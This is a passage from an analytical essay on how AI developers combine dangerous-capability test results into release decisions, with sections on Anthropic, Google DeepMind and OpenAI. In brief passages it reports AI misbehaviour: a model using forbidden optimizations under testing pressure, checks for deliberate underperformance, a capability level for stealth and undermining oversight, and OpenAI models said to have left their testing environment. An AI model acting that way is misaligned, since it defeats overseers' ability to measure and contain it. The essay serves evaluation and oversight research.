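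The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they chose the model from four candidates. The choice of model probably matters little, since all four gave similar pooled estimates. A regulator would not approve a drug on an 85.5% probability of some benefit, but a developer worried about missing a danger should take that probability more seriously, though "some benefit" includes effects too small to matter.

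### Lenient correction and its cost

The argument for lenient correction is that stricter correction makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose that models raise the success rate for growing cells from 55% to 70%. In a trial of this size, an uncorrected test would detect the increase about 55% of the time, but a test with Bonferroni's correction for four tasks would detect it only about 32% of the time. The null hypothesis here is that the models are safe, and European regulators objected to correcting tests of that kind in drug trials because of the same loss of power.

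With enough tasks, however, a lenient rule will produce a positive result for any model. If the tasks are independent and the model gives no help, the chance of at least one uncorrected p-value of 5% or less is 19% for four tasks, 68% for 22 and 95% for 60. The best result in this trial, a p-value of 0.059, is not surprising either, because under the same assumptions the smallest of four p-values would be that low or lower about one time in five.

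Very hard tasks can also cause false alarms. If nobody succeeds without a model and somebody succeeds with one, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. But even if the true success rate were 1% in both groups, about a quarter of trials this size would have no successes without the model and at least one with it.

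Reporting raw and corrected p-values side by side shows readers how much the correction matters, but it does not settle which should trigger action. With four tasks, a raw p-value could reasonably trigger a larger trial, since a harmless model would trigger one only about a fifth of the time. With hundreds of tasks, almost every model would trigger a larger trial, just as almost every chemical tested positive at least once in the battery of gene-damage tests, so controlling the false discovery rate would be a better compromise.

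### How Google DeepMind used the trial

Before the trial was published, Google DeepMind cited the preliminary results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). They were among the reasons, along with the company's own tests, for concluding that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trial had tested an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company called the results "a useful signal" of how information from language models translates into laboratory work.

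That description is fair, but the report gives no figures from the trial and sets no margin for an acceptable effect. It says its results, including the trial's, "do not show evidence" of uplift large enough to cause severe additional harm. An equivalence test would have required the company to state how much uplift the trial could rule out, and to explain why the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro should hold for its successor.

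Developers will often have to rely on results for older models, because a trial like this takes months and they usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Companies launched four new frontier models while this trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests can be trusted. He adds that this makes sense only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download.

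## Claude Opus 4.5: most task thresholds crossed, the capability still judged absent

Between laboratory trials, developers rely mostly on quicker tests that a model takes by itself. Anthropic used a set of these to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could do the job of a junior AI researcher. The model crossed most of the thresholds, but Anthropic had concluded that it could not do the job by the time it was released in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report published with the model, lists the tests, thresholds and results, so readers can work out what conclusions other decision rules would have led to.

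### The threshold and its consequences

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets *capability thresholds*, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. One threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that such a model could speed up AI progress so much that Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk would no longer keep up.

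A model at this level needs security against theft that meets Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which Opus 4.5 already met. Anthropic must also make a written case that it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If Anthropic had wrongly concluded that Opus 4.5 had reached this level, the main extra work would therefore have been writing that case.

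Most of the tests were *rule-out* tests. Anthropic concludes that the capability is absent if the model scores below the threshold, but a score above it means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. In hypothesis-testing terms, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and a low score rejects it. Other tests, called *rule-in* tests, have higher thresholds and are used to find positive signs of a capability. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on all the evidence, so neither kind of test is automatically decisive.

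| Test | Threshold | Result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems | More than half of 45 | 21 | No |
| Speeding up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) | 100-fold | 252-fold | Yes |
| Forecasting, easy version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.66 | Yes |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.71 | No |
| Helping a weaker model do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
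| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 16.5-fold | Yes |
| Training a four-legged robot to move, two versions | 12 | 19.5 and 19.2 | Yes, both |
| Writing a compiler, basic checks | 90% | 93.7% | Yes |
| Writing a compiler, complex checks | 90% | 69.4% | No |
| Second suite of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | Yes |
| Staff survey | Half say it could replace a junior researcher, or median productivity triples | 0 of 18, median doubles | No |

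The software problems test for the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which is a lower threshold than AI R&D-4. Without them and the survey, there are ten results for AI R&D-4, and eight of them crossed their task thresholds.

### Three rules applied to the same results

Under an any-signal rule, Opus 4.5 would have counted as dangerous because it crossed at least one threshold. As with the heart-rhythm tests, adding more tests under this rule cannot increase the chance of missing a danger.

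If a model had to cross every threshold to be judged capable, Claude Opus 4.5 would have been cleared, because it fell short on the hard forecasting task and the complex compiler checks. There is a reasonable argument for this rule. If a junior researcher could do every task in the set, a model that fails one can't fully replace that researcher. But a capable model can also fall short because of a badly written prompt, a software fault or bad luck. If each of ten tests independently has a 5% chance of such a failure, a dangerous model will fall short on at least one about 40% of the time, and the rule will clear it.

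The conclusion drawn from a weighted average depends on the weights. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it crosses at least half the thresholds by weight. With equal weights, Opus 4.5 crosses 80%. But Anthropic also estimated how long a human expert would need for seven of the ten results. The complex compiler checks would take 40 hours, and the other six about 34 hours in total. If those seven results are weighted by hours, the model crosses only 46%.

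| Rule for flagging the model | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any threshold crossed | 8 of 10 crossed | Dangerous |
| Every threshold crossed | 2 of 10 not crossed | Safe |
| At least half crossed, equal weights | 80% | Dangerous |
| At least half crossed, weighted by expert hours | 46% | Safe |

Averaging the scores themselves would also be a problem, because the training speed-up, at four times its threshold, could make up for a poor compiler score, much as fewer heart attacks made up for extra deaths in the POISE composite.

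The score on Anthropic's second suite is itself an average, with each task weighted by its quality and by how well it covers the skills the company's researchers need. The result was 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6, so a small change in the weights could have reversed the outcome. For example, moving 5% of the total weight from a task on which the model scored 0.7 to one on which it scored 0.6 would have lowered the average to 0.599.

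### What a crossed threshold shows

Anthropic applied none of these rules. It argued that a model could pass the tests and still be unable to do a researcher's job, because the tasks are short, well-defined pieces of the work, while the whole job requires weeks of self-directed effort, judgment about what matters and cooperation with colleagues.

The logic is sound, and it also makes a low score more informative than a high one. Suppose that 95% of models with the capability would cross any given threshold, and so would 60% of models without it. One crossing would raise the probability that a model has the capability from 5% to only about 8%. A score below the threshold would be eight times as likely from a model without the capability as from one with it. If the ten results were independent, eight crossings and two scores below the threshold would together lower the probability from 5% to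 about 3%.

But the 95% is a guess. If a model with the capability had only an 85% chance of crossing each threshold, the same ten results would raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 11%. Toxicologists could measure the sensitivity of their gene-damage tests on known carcinogens, but Anthropic couldn't do the same for its tests because it had no model that it knew could do a researcher's job. Giving the tests to junior researchers would partly make up for this. If many of them also failed the 40-hour compiler task, a model's failure on it would be weak evidence that the model couldn't replace them.

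Anthropic also thought it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" the thresholds. This was true of the second suite, but the kernel speed-up was two and a half times its threshold and the training speed-up was four times its threshold.

Anthropic compares scores with thresholds without a margin for error, which is another weakness when a result is very close to the threshold. If a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, its average score will fall below it about half the time, so the chance of missing a danger there is about 50%. The heart-rhythm rule keeps that chance at 5% by requiring the upper confidence bound to be below the limit.

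One of the biology tests of Opus 4.5 also ended close to its threshold. In a trial, experts with PhDs wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The preregistered threshold was a ratio above 2, so the result fell short, but an estimate of 1.97 can hardly rule out a true ratio of 2.

### The best of several attempts

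For many tasks, Anthropic reported the model's best attempt. It also tested several versions of the model saved during training and took the highest score among them. On the text-based task, the best score was 0.975 but the mean was below the threshold of 0.9, so scoring by the mean would reduce the number of crossings from eight to seven. On the kernel task, the mean was also above the threshold.

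Taking the best attempt is an any-signal rule within a single task, so each extra attempt is another chance to cross the threshold. 

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports 30 attempts per test. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 5% chance of crossing the threshold on each attempt has a 79% chance of crossing it at least once in 30.

In a safety test, this errs on the side of caution, because it makes missed dangers rarer and false alarms more common. But it also makes scores from different tests hard to compare. The result for the software problems is an average over ten runs. If the number solved varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of ten runs would typically solve about 23 of the 45 problems, just over half. This difference in scoring could partly explain why Opus 4.5 failed the software test but crossed most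 thresholds on tasks that Anthropic considers harder.

Scoring a model by its best attempt suits the kernel task better than it suits the question of whether the model could do a researcher's whole job. An engineer can have the model write a program 30 times and keep the fastest version, because speed is easy to measure. A model that replaces a researcher has to produce good work most of the time, often on questions where nobody can easily tell which of 30 answers is right.

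High scores can also come from breaking the rules. In two other versions of the kernel task, Anthropic's testing software kept asking the model whether it could do more. This often led the model to use optimizations that the instructions forbade, so Anthropic dropped both versions.

### Eighteen members of staff

Once the task scores could no longer rule out the capability, Anthropic based much of its judgment on a survey that it described as new. Eighteen technical staff, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. None thought it could fully automate the job of a junior researcher, though two called it a near-complete replacement for one, with significant caveats.

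The survey's own threshold was lenient. Even if eight of the 18 respondents had said that the model could replace a junior researcher, the survey would still have counted towards ruling that out. The median productivity gain also had to be below threefold, and it was twofold (100%). But the mean was 3.2-fold (220%), so a rule based on the mean would not have ruled out the capability. The median is the more sensible choice for a small group with a few very high estimates, provided Anthropic chose it before seeing the answers.

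Even if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, the fact that none of them said yes would be compatible with up to about 15% of all staff saying yes. The larger problem is that they could all be wrong in the same way, because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model and used it through the same tools. Asking more colleagues would not correct a shared mistake.

Anthropic had previously based such decisions on automated tests, and gave the survey this weight only after the model had crossed most of the tests' thresholds. A drug company that missed its planned endpoints could not base a claim on a new one. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic does not treat a crossed rule-out threshold as proof of danger. But if a developer looks for another source of reassurance whenever one fails, it will usually find one eventually, even if the model is dangerous.

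### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Six months earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had responded to similar uncertainty by releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. These safeguards are meant for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before.

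The safeguards included tighter security and classifiers that block certain harmful exchanges about biological weapons. The classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. But Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary, so the effects of a false alarm would have been largely reversible.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that the tests did not strongly show that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking the precaution. These conclusions are compatible. A model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous, so it does not justify rejecting the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

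With Opus 4.5, Anthropic responded to an ambiguous result with a survey, then concluded that the capability was absent. It had some grounds for treating the two situations differently. AI R&D-4 is a much more demanding threshold, and the security it requires was already in place. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, and after a preliminary audit it was confident that it could make at least as strong a case for Opus 4.5.

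But that confidence also suggests the case would not have been very hard to write. Anthropic promised to write one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not it thought the model had reached the threshold. This was the same kind of precaution it took in May, but it could have started one model earlier, with Opus 4.5.

### Opus 4.6 and the retired tests

By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic considered most of its automated tests *saturated*: models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. The model's best kernel speed-up was 190-fold with the usual *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 427-fold with an experimental one. Only the second result passed the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. The company called its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 "more tenuous"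 than for any earlier model, and said it would stop using the first suite, which contains all the individual tasks except the software problems.

However, Opus 4.6 did not cross every threshold.

| Test | Needed to cross | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Compiler, complex checks | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Hard software problems | More than 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 |

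The newer model did slightly worse on the forecasting and compiler tests. These were the only tests in the first suite whose results could still count against the capability, and Anthropic retired them along with the saturated ones. A score that doesn't rise as models improve may mean that the test is faulty or that it measures something models still lack. It would have been worth finding out which before dropping the tests.

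The decision therefore depended on the staff survey even more than before. This time Anthropic set no threshold in advance and asked 16 people, including some who were not heavy users, whether better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that each had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16.

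Anthropic had a reason to question the five again, because several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But rechecking only the alarming answers has the same flaw as informally resampling only the wells with high readings. It can correct false alarms but not missed dangers, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had underestimated the model. The follow-up was also unnecessary under the November rule, since five of 16 is less than half.

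METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found other problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as a no. Staff could see from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule the threshold in or out, and Anthropic introduced the main question as one about capabilities it did not expect to see. According to METR, one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR had also learned from its own trials that people are poor judges of how much AI helps their work.

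Anthropic also changed the threshold in the biology trial. For Opus 4.5, an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 in the virus plans would have been an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit to 1.8 after consulting experts, which made it harder for a model to cross. The average was 6.6, so the verdict would have been the same under either limit. But a threshold loses much of its value as a commitment if the developer moves it between models, even for a good reason.

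### A new policy and a comparison with earlier models

Anthropic (2023) has kept a public log of changes to its policy since publishing the first version. On 10 February 2026 it wrote there that ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". On the same day it published the promised sabotage report for Opus 4.6, even though it had judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, so this safeguard, at least, no longer depended on the survey.

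Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version built around regular risk reports on all its deployed models. A model would now reach the AI research threshold by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, rather than doubling researchers' productivity.

The new threshold addresses METR's objection to the old one, that AI progress could speed up enormously if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction of the research. But a set of short tasks cannot measure the pace of progress, and a company may not be able to confirm that the pace has doubled until some time afterwards.

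Later system cards rely on comparisons between models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low.

A comparison like this saves work and avoids some of the problems with saturated tests, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second. "Overall" is also an aggregate judgment, like the global index in the hormone trials, so a model can be no better on average and still be better at the one capability that matters. Nor does a comparison help when a model is more capable than its predecessors, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model called it the company's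 most capable to date, with a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons two days before it released Opus 4.8, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the change weakened the policy. The old wording covered significant help of any kind, whereas the new wording requires a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic may be right that such expertise is the main obstacle, but every model that reaches the new threshold would also have reached the old one, so the change can only reduce the number of models that need extra safeguards.

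### The case for expert judgment and the case against it

The best argument for expert judgment is that it was probably right. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Opus 4.5 was weaker on most of the tests, so it was very probably below the threshold as well, yet an any-signal rule would have flagged both models.

Experts can also notice weaknesses that a score doesn't reflect. Staff who used Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that it lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. A developer would find it hard to write fixed tests for all such weaknesses before knowing what they are.

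But the carvedilol trials showed that a correct conclusion can rest on weak evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's original risk report. It was persuaded mainly by its own tests and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

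Expert judgment also has no known error rate, so nobody can calculate how often a survey like Anthropic's would clear a dangerous model. The people making the judgment also have a commercial reason to prefer one answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was safe to release under ASL-3 but thought the system for deciding this had "broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

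Some of these faults are easy to fix without giving up expert judgment. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for respondents who think the chance is below 1%. Anthropic could also follow up with every respondent or with none, and ask the same question about each model. Most importantly, it should decide beforehand how many yes answers would change its conclusion. The survey for Opus 4.6 had no such number, so no result would have obliged the company to act.

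## Google DeepMind and OpenAI: thresholds that call for a closer look before a verdict

Anthropic compared each task score with a single threshold and then had to argue about what it meant when a score crossed it. Google DeepMind uses two thresholds for each danger. If a model reaches the lower one, the company assesses it more fully to decide whether it has also reached the higher one. OpenAI likewise went from a suspicion about GPT-6 Astra to a verdict in August and September 2026, and restricted the model in between.

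### An alert threshold below a critical level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version of a policy the company first published in May 2024. Its higher threshold is the *critical capability level*, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no test can measure directly.

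The company therefore runs *early-warning evaluations* and sets an *alert threshold* for each critical level. The alert can depend on test scores, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches the threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level, consulting outside experts if it sees a need, and draws up a response plan.

The alert also has to allow for progress between assessments. If models typically gain four points on a test from one assessment to the next, an alert set three points below the critical level could come too late. If the company thinks the gap has become too small, it can test more often or set the alert at a lower score.

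In the fuller assessment, the null hypothesis is in effect that the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind says that if the evidence cannot exclude the critical level, it labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards. It also allows a safety margin for uncertainty. But it does not state an acceptable probability of clearing a dangerous model, so the test has no stated alpha. A groundwater operator can calculate a combined error rate for a sample and a resample, but no one can do this for the alert and the assessment.

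### Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported Gemini 3 Pro's results on two sets of cybersecurity challenges. The older set has 50 challenges, each testing one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known software flaw. The company focused on the 12 hardest, which are at the level of an experienced professional. The newer set has 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which the model may have to break in, map the network and break in again.

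Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but solved none of the 13 newer ones end to end. Its score on the older challenges put it above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The company scored the older set of challenges cautiously, which suits an alert. It counted a challenge as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. It also counted two challenges that the model had solved through an unintended shortcut, because the company's experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

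But Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard challenge, Gemini 3 Pro had 75 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 39% chance of solving a challenge in 50 attempts, 53% in 75 and 63% in 100. Gemini 3 Pro also had more tools and could take more steps per attempt, so some of the rise from six to 11 may reflect the test conditions.

The verdict rests largely on the zero out of 13. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critical level concerns how much a model helps human attackers, who could carry out some stages of an attack themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) had similarly said that another set of autonomous challenges could not rule out this level, because people might get significant help with phases the set did not cover.

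Suppose an attack has five stages and a model has a one-in-five chance of completing each. It will complete all five once in 3,125 attempts on average. If it makes 75 attempts at each of 13 such challenges, it has a 73% chance of solving none. But an attacker who could retry each stage separately would need only 25 attempts on average. Results for the separate stages would therefore be more informative, but the company gave only the end-to-end figure, which it called preliminary.

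Deliberate underperformance would also produce a zero. The company checked for it and found none, although in some tests the model's reasoning showed that it recognised the environment was artificial. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had more trouble with hard ones, which supports the company's verdict. The company did not publish how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to solve to change that verdict, or a number for the alert.

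### An average for machine-learning research

Google DeepMind used an aggregate score for machine-learning research, so a high score on one task was not enough to raise an alert. Gemini 3 Pro attempted five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that each take a person several hours. The other two require internet access.

On four of the tasks, the model's score was its best result from 16 two-hour attempts. The fifth task was an experiment on how performance grows with a model's size. The model is not given its scores on that task, so it could not pick out its best attempt. The company used the average instead, which matches what a user could do in practice.

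Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the tasks and about the same on the others. The aggregate was still "substantially below" the alert threshold, so the company concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of a research team. The company gave no figure for either, but the threshold must be fairly high, because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had averaged 0.96, on a scale where 1 matches a carefully produced human solution, and also fell short.

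An average works better for judging full automation than for judging a second critical level, which concerns speeding up AI progress. A model that cannot replace a team could still speed up much of the team's work. METR made this objection to Anthropic's old threshold. If five kinds of work take equal time and a model makes two of them ten times faster, the whole job takes 64% as long as before, so research moves about 1.6 times as fast.

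In August 2025, the company's definition of this second level gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. By November, it required progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gave no figure, so a reader can no longer tell whether a 1.6-fold increase would count.

### The biology alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind had faced a harder decision in August 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. The model reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

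The two main reasons for this alert were expert judgment and the model's general capabilities. Eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial help with some stages compared with searching the web. In separate outside testing, the model gave some specific and usable technical answers, but also made errors that only an expert would notice. The company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level.

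The company released the model while it investigated further, with extra safeguards including measures to block dangerous answers, usage limits, automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and the power to close accounts. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards had dealt with the risks. Security against theft already met the company's standard for the critical level.

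In November, the company reported that its later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL [critical capability level] was not met". It did not describe the analysis, so outsiders cannot check whether the alarm was false.

Even if it was, the interim safeguards may have been justified. If one alert in ten is correct and each investigation takes 15 weeks, roughly as long as this one, putting safeguards on ten flagged models would mean 135 weeks of unnecessary restrictions and 15 weeks of protection against a dangerous model. That is worthwhile if a week of the dangerous model without safeguards does more than nine times as much harm as a week of unnecessary restrictions, however long the investigations take. A model that could help with weapons capable of killing large numbers of people would easily meet that condition.

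### A better threshold or a moved one

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for these weapons, even though it did at least as well as Deep Think on some of the tests. It improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found minimal benefit over the web, mostly in time saved.

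Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September, between the two reports. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" the critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Google DeepMind later described the revised framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

The old critical level covered significant help that substantially increased the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new one is easier to reach in that it also covers attackers with moderate resources, but it may be harder to reach in that the help must result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The revision therefore did not simply loosen the threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert under the new framework.

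A reader would need four results to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the threshold, but the company's two reports include only two of them.

| Model | Old weapons alert | New weapons alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is reassuring about the model if Deep Think would also have reached the new alert threshold. If not, the new threshold could explain why Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert. Google DeepMind could probably fill in most of the table from results it already has.

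The timing calls for caution because the people who revised the framework could already have known which result set off the old alert. A change is more credible if the company publishes the old and new thresholds side by side and gives a reason that would hold whatever the latest model had scored. "Better calibrated to real harm" could be such a reason, but nobody outside the company can check it without the thresholds.

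The current framework explicitly lets the company update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A drug company could not treat a primary endpoint this way. The rule is more defensible for an alert, which does not clear a model by itself and becomes useless if every new model sets it off. But a company that raises the alert after each false alarm will eventually leave no gap between it and the critical level. A fixed critical level would limit how far the alert could move, but the company changed the wording of both the weapons and cyber levels in September 2025.

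In this case the change had little practical effect, because Gemini 3 Pro kept its weapons safeguards as a precaution.

### Tracked levels and Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *tracked capability levels* for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers *stealth* (getting around basic oversight) and *situational awareness* (working out and using details of the setting the model runs in). An alert means that a model may be nearing a critical level, whereas a tracked level marks a capability that the company considers risky in itself. When a model reaches a tracked level, the company has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't need the safety case required at a critical level.

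In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomes the earlier warning but objects that the company does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. This gap is serious because the tracked and critical levels for weapons are otherwise very similar.

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness has the same wording as a level that the company classed as critical in 2025, so a model that reaches it now falls into a less serious category. However, the obligation may have become firmer, because reaching the tracked level leads to periodic risk assessments, whereas the 2025 version was exploratory and had no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. The definition is also unusually cautious, because a model reaches the level as soon as the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly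 undermine human control.

Gemini 3.1 Pro again reached the cyber alert level but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind was less certain about that model's successor, Gemini 4 Argon. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses critical and tracked levels separately. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*. There, the company says it cannot rule out that the model without safeguards is "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

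The word "approaching" makes the new phrase ambiguous. It could mean that a model might already have reached the critical level, as "cannot rule out" did in 2025, or that the model is only getting close, which the alert covered then.

The release was cautious under both readings. Google introduced Argon on 30 September and at first limited it to trusted cyber defenders while it worked on safeguards and took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google wanted stronger protection in four areas before a wider release: misuse, malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the closed environments in which the model runs. The trusted defenders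 received a version without the cyber restrictions because these would have blocked much of their work.

For machine-learning research, the Argon report also assesses more broadly how far AI has automated the company's own work. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, although some parts are becoming automated. This assessment is closer than a benchmark average to what the critical level describes, but it depends more on judgment.

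### OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

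On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level. It said only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The wider rollout began two days later, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in question | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
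| "Cannot rule out" | August 2025, at release | 7 August 2026, before release |
| Restrictions during the check | Safeguards on public use | Pause on internal work without tighter controls |
| Verdict | Not reached, reported in November 2025 | Reached, 1 September 2026 |

OpenAI's restrictions applied inside the company, which matters because a model can do harm before its release. Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI models had already left their testing environment and accessed platforms on the open internet. If OpenAI had waited for a verdict before tightening its controls, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under the old controls for another 25 days. According to Google DeepMind, waiting would have done no harm with Deep Think, but the company could not have known that in August 2025.

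The verdict on Astra did not prevent its release either, but it determined who could use which capabilities, much as the label on an approved drug can restrict its use.

### What the companies leave to judgment

Google DeepMind publishes its definitions of the critical levels, many test scores and, for the cyber challenges, the number of attempts behind each score. It does not publish a rule for combining the scores. Cybersecurity experts review the results before the company decides on the cyber level. The company describes its decision on weapons as "holistic" and "expert-led". According to the framework, assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

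After a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind's own model adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer used it, each could justify its own weak safeguards by pointing to the others'. The GovAI commentary adds that the framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

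The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also separates a first signal from a verdict. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds" and can be followed by "deep dives", such as testing by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and advises the company's leaders. The framework has no formula for combining the results. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the framework may soon be out of date.

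Mowshowitz thinks the major developers have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but says that "no one is willing to commit to anything". He argues that holistic assessment works only in a company with a strong safety culture. Google DeepMind could start making commitments by stating, before it tests its next model, how many of the 13 simulated attacks the model must complete before the company stops treating it as below the critical level.

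## A written decision rule for 300 evaluation tasks

A developer that tests a model on hundreds of tasks needs to decide in advance how to combine the results. In an invented example, the suite has 300 tasks, and the model attempts each one 20 times. A harmless model succeeds on 5% of attempts through luck, and a model with a dangerous skill succeeds on 30% of attempts at any task that uses that skill. We first assume that all attempts are independent. The null hypothesis is that the model is harmless, with a 5% success rate on every task.

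### Four rules for the same suite

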